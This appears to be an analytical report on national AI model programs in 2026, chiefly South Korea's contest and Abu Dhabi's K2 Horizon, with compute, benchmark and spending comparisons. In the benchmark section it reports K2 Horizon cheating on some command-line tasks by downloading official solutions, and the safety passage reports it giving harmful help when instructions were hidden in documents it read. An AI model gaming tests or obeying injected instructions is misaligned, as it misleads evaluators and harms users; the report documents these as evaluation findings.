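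The second method starts from the number of chips. SK Telecom's 73-day run began on 1,024 H200s and went up to 1,536 "after several days", so it took between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU-hours. The true figure is near the top of that range because most of the run used the larger number of chips. If the increase came after a week, the run took about 2.6 million GPU-hours.

SK Telecom changed the number of chips because it had overestimated their speed. It had assumed, from DeepSeek's published results, that each chip would sustain 384 trillion operations a second, but in the first tests each reached only 95 trillion. DeepSeek's communication software works best with direct access to fast network hardware, and SK Telecom's managed cloud provided less direct access. The engineers raised the speed to 261 trillion by changing how they spread the model over the chips, then to 302 trillion by switching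 much of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers and merging some calculations. That was still a fifth below the plan, so the company added 512 chips to finish on time.

| Method | Inputs | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations, stages as itemised | 9.26 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Counting operations, rounded total | 10 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| SK Telecom's original plan | 1,024 chips, 75 days, 384 trillion a second | 2.5 × 10^24 |
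| Chips used, at the measured speed | 2.6 million GPU-hours, 302 trillion a second | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The estimates agree to within a factor of about 1.5, well inside the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for figures it is confident about. The gap is in the expected direction. If the formula is right, the chips averaged about 210 trillion operations a second over the whole run, or 70% of the speed SK Telecom measured in a test. Failures, restarts and the slower stages on long texts could easily account for the other 30%. The Swiss engineers allowed for almost the same loss when they estimated what a realistic run of Apertus would need.

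Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 30 to 50% of their peak speed. This assumption gives a much higher estimate for this run because A.X K1's chips reached only about 15% of the H200's peak of nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

A year earlier, DeepSeek had used about the same number of GPU-hours to pretrain V3 but got two-thirds more computation out of them, even though its chips had slower connections. The Korean state and SK Telecom could buy the better chips, but not a team with years of experience using them.

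#### A second model on a third of the chip time

SK Telecom released its next model, A.X K2, in August 2026. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, the same active count as A.X K1. The company planned to train it on 512 B200s for about 70 days, or 860,000 GPU-hours, a third of what A.X K1 had taken. Training on 8.2 trillion tokens took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth less than the formula gives for A.X K1.

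SK Telecom reports that A.X K2 scored on average 32.2 percentage points higher than A.X K1 across 14 Korean and international benchmarks. The company attributes the improvement mainly to its choice of training text. It had 16.2 trillion tokens available but only had time to train on about half, so it kept the most instructive documents and put the hardest ones last. The first stage of training used about 80% of the Korean web text that SK Telecom had collected but only 40% of the English, so a bigger run would have added mostly English.

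The improvement supports the claim that a government can follow the frontier, since a team that stays together learns quickly. It is weaker evidence of Korea's own progress, because by 2026 the team could copy newer published methods, including DeepSeek's way of reading long texts selectively. It could also take most of its English text from collections Nvidia had already cleaned, and generate synthetic data with better open models.

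### The second round, August 2026

Motif had less time than any other competitor. When it previewed its model, Motif 3, in July, it reported that about 30 developers had worked for five months with some 700 state-supplied chips (Seo 2026, *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*). The model has 314 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active. At the price the ministry expects to pay for B200s in the third round, 700 chips for five months would cost about $17 million.

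The preview scored 44 on the Intelligence Index, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the final version scored 47. The ministry's own announcement ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. These are the scores that Artificial Analysis published on 13 August, all on version 4.1.1 of the index:

| Team | Model | Intelligence Index | Points in the contest, out of 25 | Outcome |
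|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 11.9 | eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | about 9.3 | continued |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | about 8.8 | continued |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | about 7.8 | continued |

The ministry published Motif's points. The others follow from dividing each score by four, which is how 47.4, Motif's unrounded score, becomes 11.9.

Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, said the result proved that Korea could develop a model at the global frontier through technology, without capital. The company estimated that it was three to five months behind the leading models, but GPT-5.4 had reached 51 on the index in March, so a model that scored 47 in mid-August was more than five months behind. It was still a remarkable result for a team of 30. Among national programs, it is the strongest evidence that a government can follow the frontier at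 a modest price, provided that it happens to fund the right people.

LG had led the benchmark part of the first round with 33.6 points out of 40 (Seo, 13 August), but now came last on the index. LG said that it had greatly enlarged its model, and that a modest gain at this stage was a technical test it had to go through on the way to frontier-class models (Ahn and Seo, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

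#### Why the highest scorer went out

On 18 August the ministry announced that Motif had been eliminated. The index counted for only a quarter of the marks. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (Seo, 2026) gives the fuller figures the ministry released two days later.

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Who judged | Average of the four teams | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | Artificial Analysis | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
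| Korean state tests | 15 | National Information Society Agency | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Expert assessment | 35 | 10 outside experts | 28.75 | LG, 29.5 |
| Professional users | 15 | 49 heads of AI start-ups | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| General public | 10 | 185 people chosen at random by age and sex | 7.03 | LG, 7.6 |

Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said that Motif's technology was outstanding but that its usability and applicability had rated somewhat lower than the others'. He added that the gaps were too small for any single category to have been decisive. After the first round, the ministry had raised the expert mark for a project's wider effects and contribution from 10 points to 15, in response to calls for more attention to independence and practical use.

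Across all the benchmarks, the first and last teams were 4.0 points apart, and the scores above imply that these were Motif and LG respectively. LG still finished ahead of Motif overall, so the experts and users together must have scored Motif more than 4 points below LG. The experts can account for at most 2.4 of those points, the gap between their highest and lowest totals. Ahn quotes Ryu as saying that the general public's marks did not change the outcome. If so, the 49 start-up heads rated Motif at least 1.6 points out of 15 below LG, and a panel of 49 people helped decide which model the country would keep funding.

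The formula for converting index scores mattered just as much. The ministry divided each score by four, which reduced a 16-point difference to 4 points. No model scored near 100 on the index, so most of the 25 available points were out of reach. If the ministry had instead given the best team all 25 points and scaled the others to match, Motif would have led LG by about 8.5 points on benchmarks. Motif could have lost at most 7.4 points to LG in the other two categories, so it would have finished ahead of LG however the judges scored it, and a team other than Motif would have been eliminated.

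Lee Seung-hyun defends the result in a column, arguing that the project exists to give Korean industry and government a model they can run, that the index is mostly in English, and that a score stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. SK Telecom already served large numbers of customers, LG had experience in its own factories, and Upstage had put its model into the internet portal Daum and was working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. Motif had few public examples of large-scale use.

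That is a reasonable way to choose a supplier, but it is odd when the goal is to reach 95% of frontier performance. A company of 30 people can train a good model in five months, but it can hardly build a national customer base as well. The column's concern about training to the test was fair, and other companies had raised it too. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which said it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or of fitting the model to the tests. The ministry accepted this and left all the marks unchanged.

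### Motif's objection

Motif at first accepted the decision, but filed a formal objection nine days later. It said it was not trying to return to the contest. In *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, Yoo (2026) interprets the reversal as partly commercial, since Motif would have to sell a model that the government had placed last.

Motif asked for its detailed scores and the reasoning behind the expert marks. It also asked why a 16-point lead had shrunk to four, and whether the users had tested the models without knowing who made them. Knowing the makers could have influenced the users' ratings, since LG and SK Telecom are household names in Korea, unlike Motif.

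The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand and that it had announced them. It said the project was meant to weigh practical use along with performance, and it had limited what it published to avoid harming the companies. Rival teams complained that Motif was attacking the evaluation while leaving doubts about its own model unanswered, according to ZDNet Korea's *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (2026).

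On 10 September the state agency that runs the contest told Motif that it had rejected the objection. ZDNet Korea reported the next day that the ministry said it would explain its reasons to the company separately. The public therefore still does not know how the experts and users marked each model, and the calculation above can only set limits on those marks.

### Had the gap narrowed?

When Ryu announced the August result, he said the gap between the teams' models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round, and that this strengthened Korea's position as one of the three leading AI powers. That month his superior, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, called the project's evaluation system "lagging behind global standards". On the day Motif made its objection public, Bae also asked whether a contest designed so long ago could still be valid when the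 field changed every three to six months.

The two remarks do not strictly contradict each other, since Ryu was talking about the models and Bae about how the ministry judged them. But most of the evidence for Ryu's claim came from Motif's model, the only Korean one that had scored above 40, and the ministry removed it from the program in the same announcement. The best remaining model, Upstage's Solar Open2, scored 37, seven points below DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April that any Korean company could download. Measured by the models still in the program, the gap was wider after the announcement than before it.

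The program could have tried to shrink the gap by keeping Motif and one large company, or by asking SK Telecom to deploy Motif's model. The rules allowed neither, because they eliminated whole consortia, along with whatever each had learned. Seo (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, collects proposals for the final round, several of which concern this waste. Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University argued that what happened to the losing teams in the next six months would show whether the ministry's intentions were good. Others wanted a wider mix of benchmarks, and reproducible measures of usability, such as response times and the cost of serving users, instead of impressions.

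### The third round

The ministry had planned to choose the last two teams by the end of 2026. In September it was reportedly considering whether to drop the final evaluation and set up a special company for frontier models instead. Bae answered on Facebook on 29 September that the third round would go ahead. He argued that many industries needed models suited to their cost, speed and security requirements rather than the largest possible one. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, was not satisfied with the explanation that the field had changed. Han wrote that American and Chinese AI had been advancing in 2025 too, and that "What was lacking was our strategy."

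By October the third evaluation was under way. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were competing, and the two finalists were due in February 2027. The government had meanwhile lowered its goal. Bae told parliament that the project was now meant to bring Korean models closer to the open models used worldwide, and officials acknowledged that rapid advances elsewhere had changed conditions since they set the 95% goal. Lee names Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the model that made this clear.

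The open models are a more realistic but still demanding target. If a thousand B200s ran for all six months at the average speed of the A.X K2 run, they would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations. That is five times the compute of A.X K2 and more than twice that of DeepSeek V3, but a sixtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was 19 months old when the finalists were due. A team would also need some of those chips for experiments and post-training.

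Some Korean experts doubt that the contest still has a purpose, because the government plans to begin a separate frontier program in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer a frontier model if that program produces one. The ministry says the two projects will serve different needs, and is considering incentives for finalists that join the new one.

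## How far behind the best state-backed models stood in 2026

Motif 3 was not alone at 47 points for long. On 3 September 2026, three weeks after Artificial Analysis published the Korean scores, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released a family of models called K2 Horizon, and the largest also scored 47 on the Intelligence Index. The two models are the strongest evidence that a government can follow the frontier. K2 Horizon is the more useful one to study, because Abu Dhabi kept its program going and the developers published most of what they did. (Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3 are a different company's models, despite the similar names.)

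### From K2-65B to K2 Horizon

The university's first large model, K2-65B, had 65 billion parameters. Researchers trained it from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and published the data and code along with the weights.

In 2025 the university tried the cheaper method, further training Alibaba's Qwen to make a small reasoning model called K2 Think. *A Small LLM K2 Think from the UAE Challenges Global Giants* (Bordoloi, 2025) presented it as a compact rival to Western models. That December the university returned to its own weights with a 70-billion-parameter model, announced in MBZUAI's *K2* (2025). It then built the next K2 Think on that model, working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the American chip maker Cerebras. Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* describes the result as the first K2 Think that was open from the pretraining data to the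 final evaluation. Singapore had also moved from its own weights to foreign ones, but it did not move back.

K2 Horizon comes from the university's Institute of Foundation Models, which was founded in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris (MBZUAI, 2026). The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) credits 94 people, about three times as many as Motif had. One of the project's two leaders runs the Silicon Valley office, so the program is national more in its funding and purpose than in its workforce.

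The family has six sizes. The last column applies the usual formula to the pretraining stage.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| 36B, mixture of experts | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 6.1 × 10^23 |
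| 375B, mixture of experts | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |

Training the 375-billion-parameter flagship took half as much compute as training the 32-billion-parameter model, because the flagship uses only a sixteenth of its parameters for each token. Training all six models took about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter more than Apertus-70B alone and about a sixtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

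The team trained on servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each but did not publish how many servers it used. If the chips ran at 20 to 40% of their peak speed, pretraining the flagship model took 1.5 million to 3 million GPU-hours, or $3 million to $6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. These figures exclude the other five models, failed stretches of training, experiments, and the computing used to generate the synthetic text.

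Stretches of training often failed. The model's error sometimes jumped without warning, and 40 times the engineers had to skip the latest saved copy and return to an earlier one. At one point, the error jumped at almost the same step in five of the six attempts that got that far. A little later in the run, the engineers restarted from the same saved copy more than 40 times before going further back.

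MBZUAI also took time to deliver the openness it advertised. Eric Xing, the institute's founder, told Reuters that the release included the training data, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). But the model's download page, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, listed the data and training code as coming later, and Cornelißen's *K2 Horizon* (2026) noted the next day that the data were missing. By November the team had published 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 intermediate versions of the models. It still withheld its multilingual text, and for the later training stages it released the programs that generate the data.

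### What K2 Horizon's scores owe to other models

The flagship would pass South Korea's test of independence because its developers trained every weight from random values, but much of its training text came from foreign models. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text are synthetic. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the synthetic text that the team generated itself, including programming problems and their solutions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 solved mathematics problems. The team checked little of this text for correctness, reasoning that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens.

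For the last stage of post-training, the team mainly used answers from two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Moonshot had announced K3 only seven weeks before K2 Horizon came out. *K2-Horizon* gives the flagship's scores at three stages, so readers can see how much the last one mattered.

| Test | Before post-training | After reinforcement learning | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
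| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 37.8 | 46.1 | 70.2 |
| Bank customer service with tools (τ³-Banking) | 11.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Factual questions answered correctly (AA-Omniscience) | 23.5 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| Avoiding invented answers to those questions | 15.1 | 34.9 | 74.7 |

On the first three tests, most of the improvement came between the last two columns, when the team trained the model on about 330 billion tokens, or about 2% of its total training text. This is the clearest measurement in any national program of how much distillation can add to a score.

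Part of that gain came from fewer formatting errors rather than new skill. The command-line test requires answers in a fixed format, and after reinforcement learning the model still broke the format about three times per attempt. The final stage included examples in that format, and errors fell to about one in nine attempts. The model also learned to wait for slow programs instead of interrupting them.

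The score in the fourth row barely changed. Post-training gave the released model no more factual knowledge, but trained it to say when it could not answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered 45.5% of the factual questions correctly, nearly twice as many as the released model. A plausible explanation is that a smaller program can quickly copy a stronger model's ways of working, whereas knowledge takes more parameters and pretraining.

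A teacher model's ability also limits what another model can learn from its answers. To get past that limit, the team gave a second model the reference solution and the hidden tests, and let it give hints to the model attempting the task. This raised the share of hard tasks with at least one successful attempt from 54% to 73%. The technique still needs a strong teacher, and Abu Dhabi would have to find another if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights.

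#### Tuning to the test

The K2 team searched its training text for copies of the questions in the benchmarks it reports and removed more than 88,000 documents, though the search would miss paraphrased or translated questions. It also had GPT-5.6 Sol examine all 500 of the flagship's successful attempts at the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the flagship had cheated in 24 of them, for example by downloading the official solution from the internet. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

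K2 Horizon's index score probably slightly overstates how well it would do on tasks that nobody had in mind during training, because the team trained it towards the kinds of task in the index. They used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in five fields, then merged them into one model. Four of the nine tests in the index measure skills from those fields. The team then tested the merged model for weak spots and aimed the final stage of training at them. Every serious developer does this, and it produces real ability.

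### Scores on one version of the index

The table shows scores on versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis did not give a version number when it announced K2 Horizon's score of 47, but the K2 team reports the model's results on the nine component tests using the 4.1.1 set-up, so the score is almost certainly from version 4.1.1.

| Model | Developer | Date of score | Score |
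|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, United States | 2 September 2026 | at least 62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, United States | 2 September 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, United States | June 2026 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | July 2026 | between 51 and 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu, China | June 2026 | 51 |
| **K2 Horizon 375B** | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | 3 September 2026 | 47 |
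| **Motif 3** | Motif, South Korea | 13 August 2026 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | July 2026 | 44 |
| **Solar Open2** | Upstage, South Korea | 13 August 2026 | 37 |
| **A.X K2** | SK Telecom, South Korea | 13 August 2026 | 35 |
| **K-EXAONE 2.0** | LG, South Korea | 13 August 2026 | 31 |
| Best models from Mistral and Cohere | France and Canada | mid-August 2026 | below 47 |
| **Best European and Indian public models** | various | mid-August 2026 | below 47 |
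| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | released October 2026 | |

Models in bold had state backing. The September scores come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026), which reprints Artificial Analysis's announcements. MBZUAI's K2 Horizon scored 30 points higher than its predecessor, which had scored 17, but was still 15 points below Muse Spark 1.3, the third-best model at the time.

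The range for Kimi K3 comes from its Artificial Analysis rank, behind Claude Fable 5 and ahead of GLM-5.2. The upper limits for Mistral, Cohere and the public models come from the Korean science ministry's statement that no model from outside the United States and China scored higher than Motif 3, as reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

Mistral Large 4 has no score in the table because it came out after Artificial Analysis had replaced this version of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 55 is also left out because it comes from the newer version, 4.3.2, and scores on the two versions are not comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 scored at least 62 in early September but 53 on version 4.3.2 in October.

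#### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral and Cohere are the closest thing to a control group for national programs. Both are private companies with professional staff and paying customers, although the French government has supported Mistral and the Canadian government has supported Cohere. In August 2026 neither had a model that matched Motif 3, which a 30-person team built. This suggests that state involvement was not what held national models back, since the two companies should otherwise have been well ahead of the public programs.

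This makes bureaucracy a weaker explanation for the gap and suggests that state-backed programs lack something that private European and Canadian companies also lack. However, this is one comparison at one date, and both companies sell to businesses that may care more about price, privacy and language support than about this index.

#### The European and Indian public models

Sarvam 105B, India's best-documented public model, scored 18 in April 2026, probably on an earlier version of the index. That is 29 points below K2 Horizon, a gap too large for any plausible difference between versions to close. Sarvam improved the model in November.

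Apertus can be compared with the K2 models on older tests, but only roughly, because the K2 Horizon scores are from before post-training and the two teams ran the tests separately.

| Model | Training compute, FLOP | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B, September 2025 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 69.6 | 77.6 | 75.2 |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B, September 2026 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 80.7 | 92.3 | 85.7 |
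| K2 Horizon 375B, September 2026 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 89.5 | 95.1 | 92.1 |

The second-smallest K2 Horizon model beat Apertus-70B on all three tests with a thirteenth of the compute. It came out a year later, and its developers freely used text from foreign models, which the Swiss did only to a limited extent. About 7% of its pretraining mix was multilingual, covering 17 languages, while Apertus covers more than 1,800. But the difference is too large for the choice of languages alone to explain. Compared with Abu Dhabi's models, European public models lacked good synthetic data and post-training, not computing power.

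### The lag in months

K2 Horizon's lag depends on when a frontier model first reached 47. That date is uncertain, but other results put limits on it.

1. K2 Horizon scored 47 on 3 September 2026.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 51 in early March, so the frontier had passed 47 by then. The lag is at least six months.
3. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44, and CAISI found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. If that equivalence holds on the index, the frontier stood near 44 in August 2025 and had not yet reached 47. The lag is then at most 13 months.
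4. If the frontier rose steadily from 44 to 51 between August and March, it gained a point a month and passed 47 in about November 2025. That gives a lag of ten months.

The third step is the weakest, because DeepSeek did worse on CAISI's private tests than on public ones. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 matched American models from about February 2026. By that comparison, the frontier passed 47 in February or early March, and K2 Horizon was only six or seven months behind. A fair estimate of the gap is six to ten months, with the lower end more likely on an index made up largely of public tests.

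The same steps give the other lags. For Solar Open2, the upper limit is missing because no dated frontier score lies below 37.

| Model | Score and date | Lag at least | Lag at most | Lag if the frontier rose steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 47, 13 August 2026 | 5 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 47, 3 September 2026 | 6 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| Solar Open2 | 37, 13 August 2026 | 5 months | unknown | more than 12 months |

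By early December, MBZUAI had no newer release to score, and K2 Horizon's lag had grown by three months. GLM-5.2, by comparison, was 3.4 months behind when it came out in June.

These figures support the claim that a rich government can follow the frontier some months behind, if "some months" can mean six to ten. But when K2 Horizon came out, anyone could already download GLM-5.2 for free, and it scored four points higher.

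Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which anyone may download and run on a workstation, beat the flagship K2 Horizon on six of the eight index tests for which the technical report gives both results, despite having 27 billion parameters to K2 Horizon's 375 billion. On the command-line tasks, Qwen scored 79.8% to K2 Horizon's 70.2%. K2 Horizon won only on physics problems and factual questions. *K2-Horizon* compares Qwen only with MBZUAI's 32-billion-parameter model, which Qwen beat easily.

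Unlike Qwen users, Abu Dhabi has the training recipe for its model. Researchers can trace how K2 Horizon learned, and the institute can train another model without needing anyone else's weights.

#### A second measure

GDPval-AA provides a partial check on the index. Models complete tasks from professional work, and the rating reflects how often one model's work beats another's. This is a different kind of measurement, but it isn't independent because GDPval-AA is one of the nine tests in the index.

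K2 Horizon's rating was 1,441, against 1,498 for GLM-5.2 and 1,584 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, Sonnet 5 would win about 70% of comparisons with K2 Horizon, and GLM-5.2 about 58%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with more than twice as many active parameters, rated only 1,162. The models rank in the same order as on the index, but the gaps look smaller, as they did on the Arena leaderboard.

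Epoch AI also includes all four Korean models from August in its list of notable AI models, and the science ministry cited this as international recognition. The list covers models worth tracking, so being on it doesn't show how close a model is to the frontier.

### Harder tests

An average over nine tests can hide the differences that matter most at the frontier. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K2 Horizon solved 8.6%, GLM-5.2 solved 20.9% and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 22.9%. MBZUAI's researchers call expert-level science K2 Horizon's main gap.

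#### Research mathematics

The K2 team also built its own test, MathErrataBench, from 200 mathematics preprints whose authors later corrected them. A model reads the uncorrected version and lists the mistakes. The team counted 717 known mistakes, of which 47 were serious enough to require an essentially new proof or to invalidate much of the paper's result. The team had not trained K2 Horizon for the task, so the result is a useful check on the index.

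| Model | Mistakes found | Serious mistakes found | Papers with every mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 48.8% | 68.1% | 17.0% |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 35.7% | 55.3% | 12.0% |

GPT-6 Astra's lead is somewhat inflated because it listed about 15 mistakes per paper, while the others listed between two and seven, and the test doesn't penalize false alarms. Still, K2 Horizon missed nearly half of the 47 serious mistakes, while the best American model missed two. K2 Horizon scored 13 points below Kimi K3, one of its teachers, on a task for which it had no teacher's answers to learn from. This fits the stage-by-stage scores, in which distillation helped most where the training examples resembled the test.

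Finding errors is also easier to score than proving new results, which is what the strongest models of late 2026 are known for. K2 Horizon's published results include no attempt at an open problem.

#### Software and security

The gap is narrower in programming. On SWE-bench Pro, where a model must fix real software without internet access, K2 Horizon solved 42.6% of the tasks, compared with 48.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. On the command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 passed about 80% of the time and needed 11 steps on average, while K2 Horizon passed 70% of the time and needed 25. Errors and costs add up with each step, so that difference would probably grow on projects lasting hours or days, which neither test measures.

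K2 Horizon's published tests also don't include anything like the simulated company networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test whether a model can break in. Kimi K3 fell well short of the newest frontier models in the institute's cyber tests. K2 Horizon learned partly from K3 and scored lower on the index, so it is unlikely to do better than K3 on those tests.

The K2 team tested whether K2 Horizon refuses to cause harm. It refused most harmful requests that users stated openly, but when attackers hid instructions in a document or web page it was reading, it gave substantial harmful help in 22 of 40 trials. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 were about as likely to give usable help in those trials, and GLM-5.2 was somewhat safer. The K2 team therefore advises having a person approve the model's consequential actions and not leaving it to work unattended. A government that used K2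 Horizon on citizens' letters or case files would need staff to supervise it.

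## What the programs had to work with, compared with the frontier companies

K2 Horizon trailed the frontier by six to ten months, and most public models trailed by more. The frontier companies had more money, chips, data and experienced researchers than the programs. They also had paying customers and made decisions faster. Few programs were short of all these things, though. Switzerland, for example, used more chip time than DeepSeek but produced a much weaker model.

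### Money

CNAS adds up the AI investment that governments outside the United States and China have publicly disclosed. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of it, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. CNAS warns that these sums mix announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. The ranking therefore partly reflects how much each government has announced rather than spent.

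Only a small part of the money reaches models. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects in the index and models 32%, but a data centre costs far more than a training run, so the gap in spending must be wider. In the budget year when Japan began GENIAC, it set aside money for domestic computing capacity and for companies training models, and the companies got only about 6% of the total. The Abu Dhabi government's cloud, run by the American company Oracle, has a budget of $3.54 billion and a little over 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is nearly $900,000 per chip, so most of the budget must pay for other things. Pretraining the flagship K2 Horizon cost perhaps $3 million to $6 million in chip time.

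Anthropic's spending is unusually well documented because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $110 million a day, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. South Korea is paying about $90 million for six months of chips for its three remaining teams, roughly what Anthropic spends in 20 hours. The $1.25 billion budget for India's entire AI program equals 11 or 12 days of Anthropic's spending. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

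These comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat, because frontier companies use many of their chips to answer customers' requests. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing for customers. A national program with few users can avoid most of the second cost. Its budget should therefore be compared with about $4 billion for 2025, and with several times that for 2026 if Anthropic divided its spending the same way.

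A program meant only to follow the frontier needs much less money. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* reprints Epoch's figures for two Chinese companies. Zhipu spent about $180 million on computing for research and training in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent about $140 million in the first nine months. Any rich state could afford that. South Korea's $90 million for six months is about half of Zhipu's spending for the same length of time, and the ministry divides it among three teams, so each gets about a sixth of what Zhipu spent.

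Governments also tend to budget for one training run, which is a small part of the computing required. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 12% of MiniMax's research computing in 2025, not counting the runs for its Hailuo video models, and that OpenAI's share was similar. A grant that covers only one final run would therefore cover about an eighth of the computing these companies use to develop a model of that size.

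### Computing

The table gives chip counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. The figures for the five American companies are Epoch AI's median estimates. I counted each B200 or other Blackwell chip as two H100s.

| Who | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | December 2025 |
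| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | December 2025 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 996,000 | December 2025 |
| SpaceXAI, maker of Grok | 615,000 | December 2025 |
| DeepSeek and its parent fund | about 20,000 | early 2025 |
| Alps, the Swiss supercomputer, for all sciences | about 10,800 | 2025 |
| Abu Dhabi's government cloud | more than 8,000 | 2026 |
| South Korea's three remaining teams together | about 6,000 | second half of 2026 |
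| Sarvam, India | 4,096 | 2025 |

The company estimates are rough. Epoch gives a range of 1.0 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. But even the lowest estimate for any of the five companies is more than 25 times DeepSeek's total.

OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training in 2025, the equivalent of some 870,000 H100s. That is 145 times what South Korea's three teams have combined. Epoch's speculative estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4 is about 250 times that of SK Telecom's A.X K1. If one Korean team ran its thousand B200s without a break at the speed of the A.X K2 run, it would need about 31 years to match the Grok 4 estimate.

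The comparison is probably out of date, because companies now disclose too little for anyone to estimate their largest runs well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts earlier growth in frontier training compute at four to five times a year. If that rate continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of mid-2026 used at least 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times as much as A.X K1.

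#### Where the chips are

CNAS and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) both place 90% of AI computing in the United States and China. The *Blueprint* gives the United States about 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Its figures for October 2025 are 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 members combined.

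These numbers can't be complete, since OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million two months later, mostly in the United States. The shares may still be roughly right if the count missed a similar proportion of each country's data centres, but that is doubtful for China, whose companies have reasons to hide their chips. Another estimate, cited by the consultancy BCG (2026), puts American AI computing power at eight times China's, compared with less than five times in these figures.

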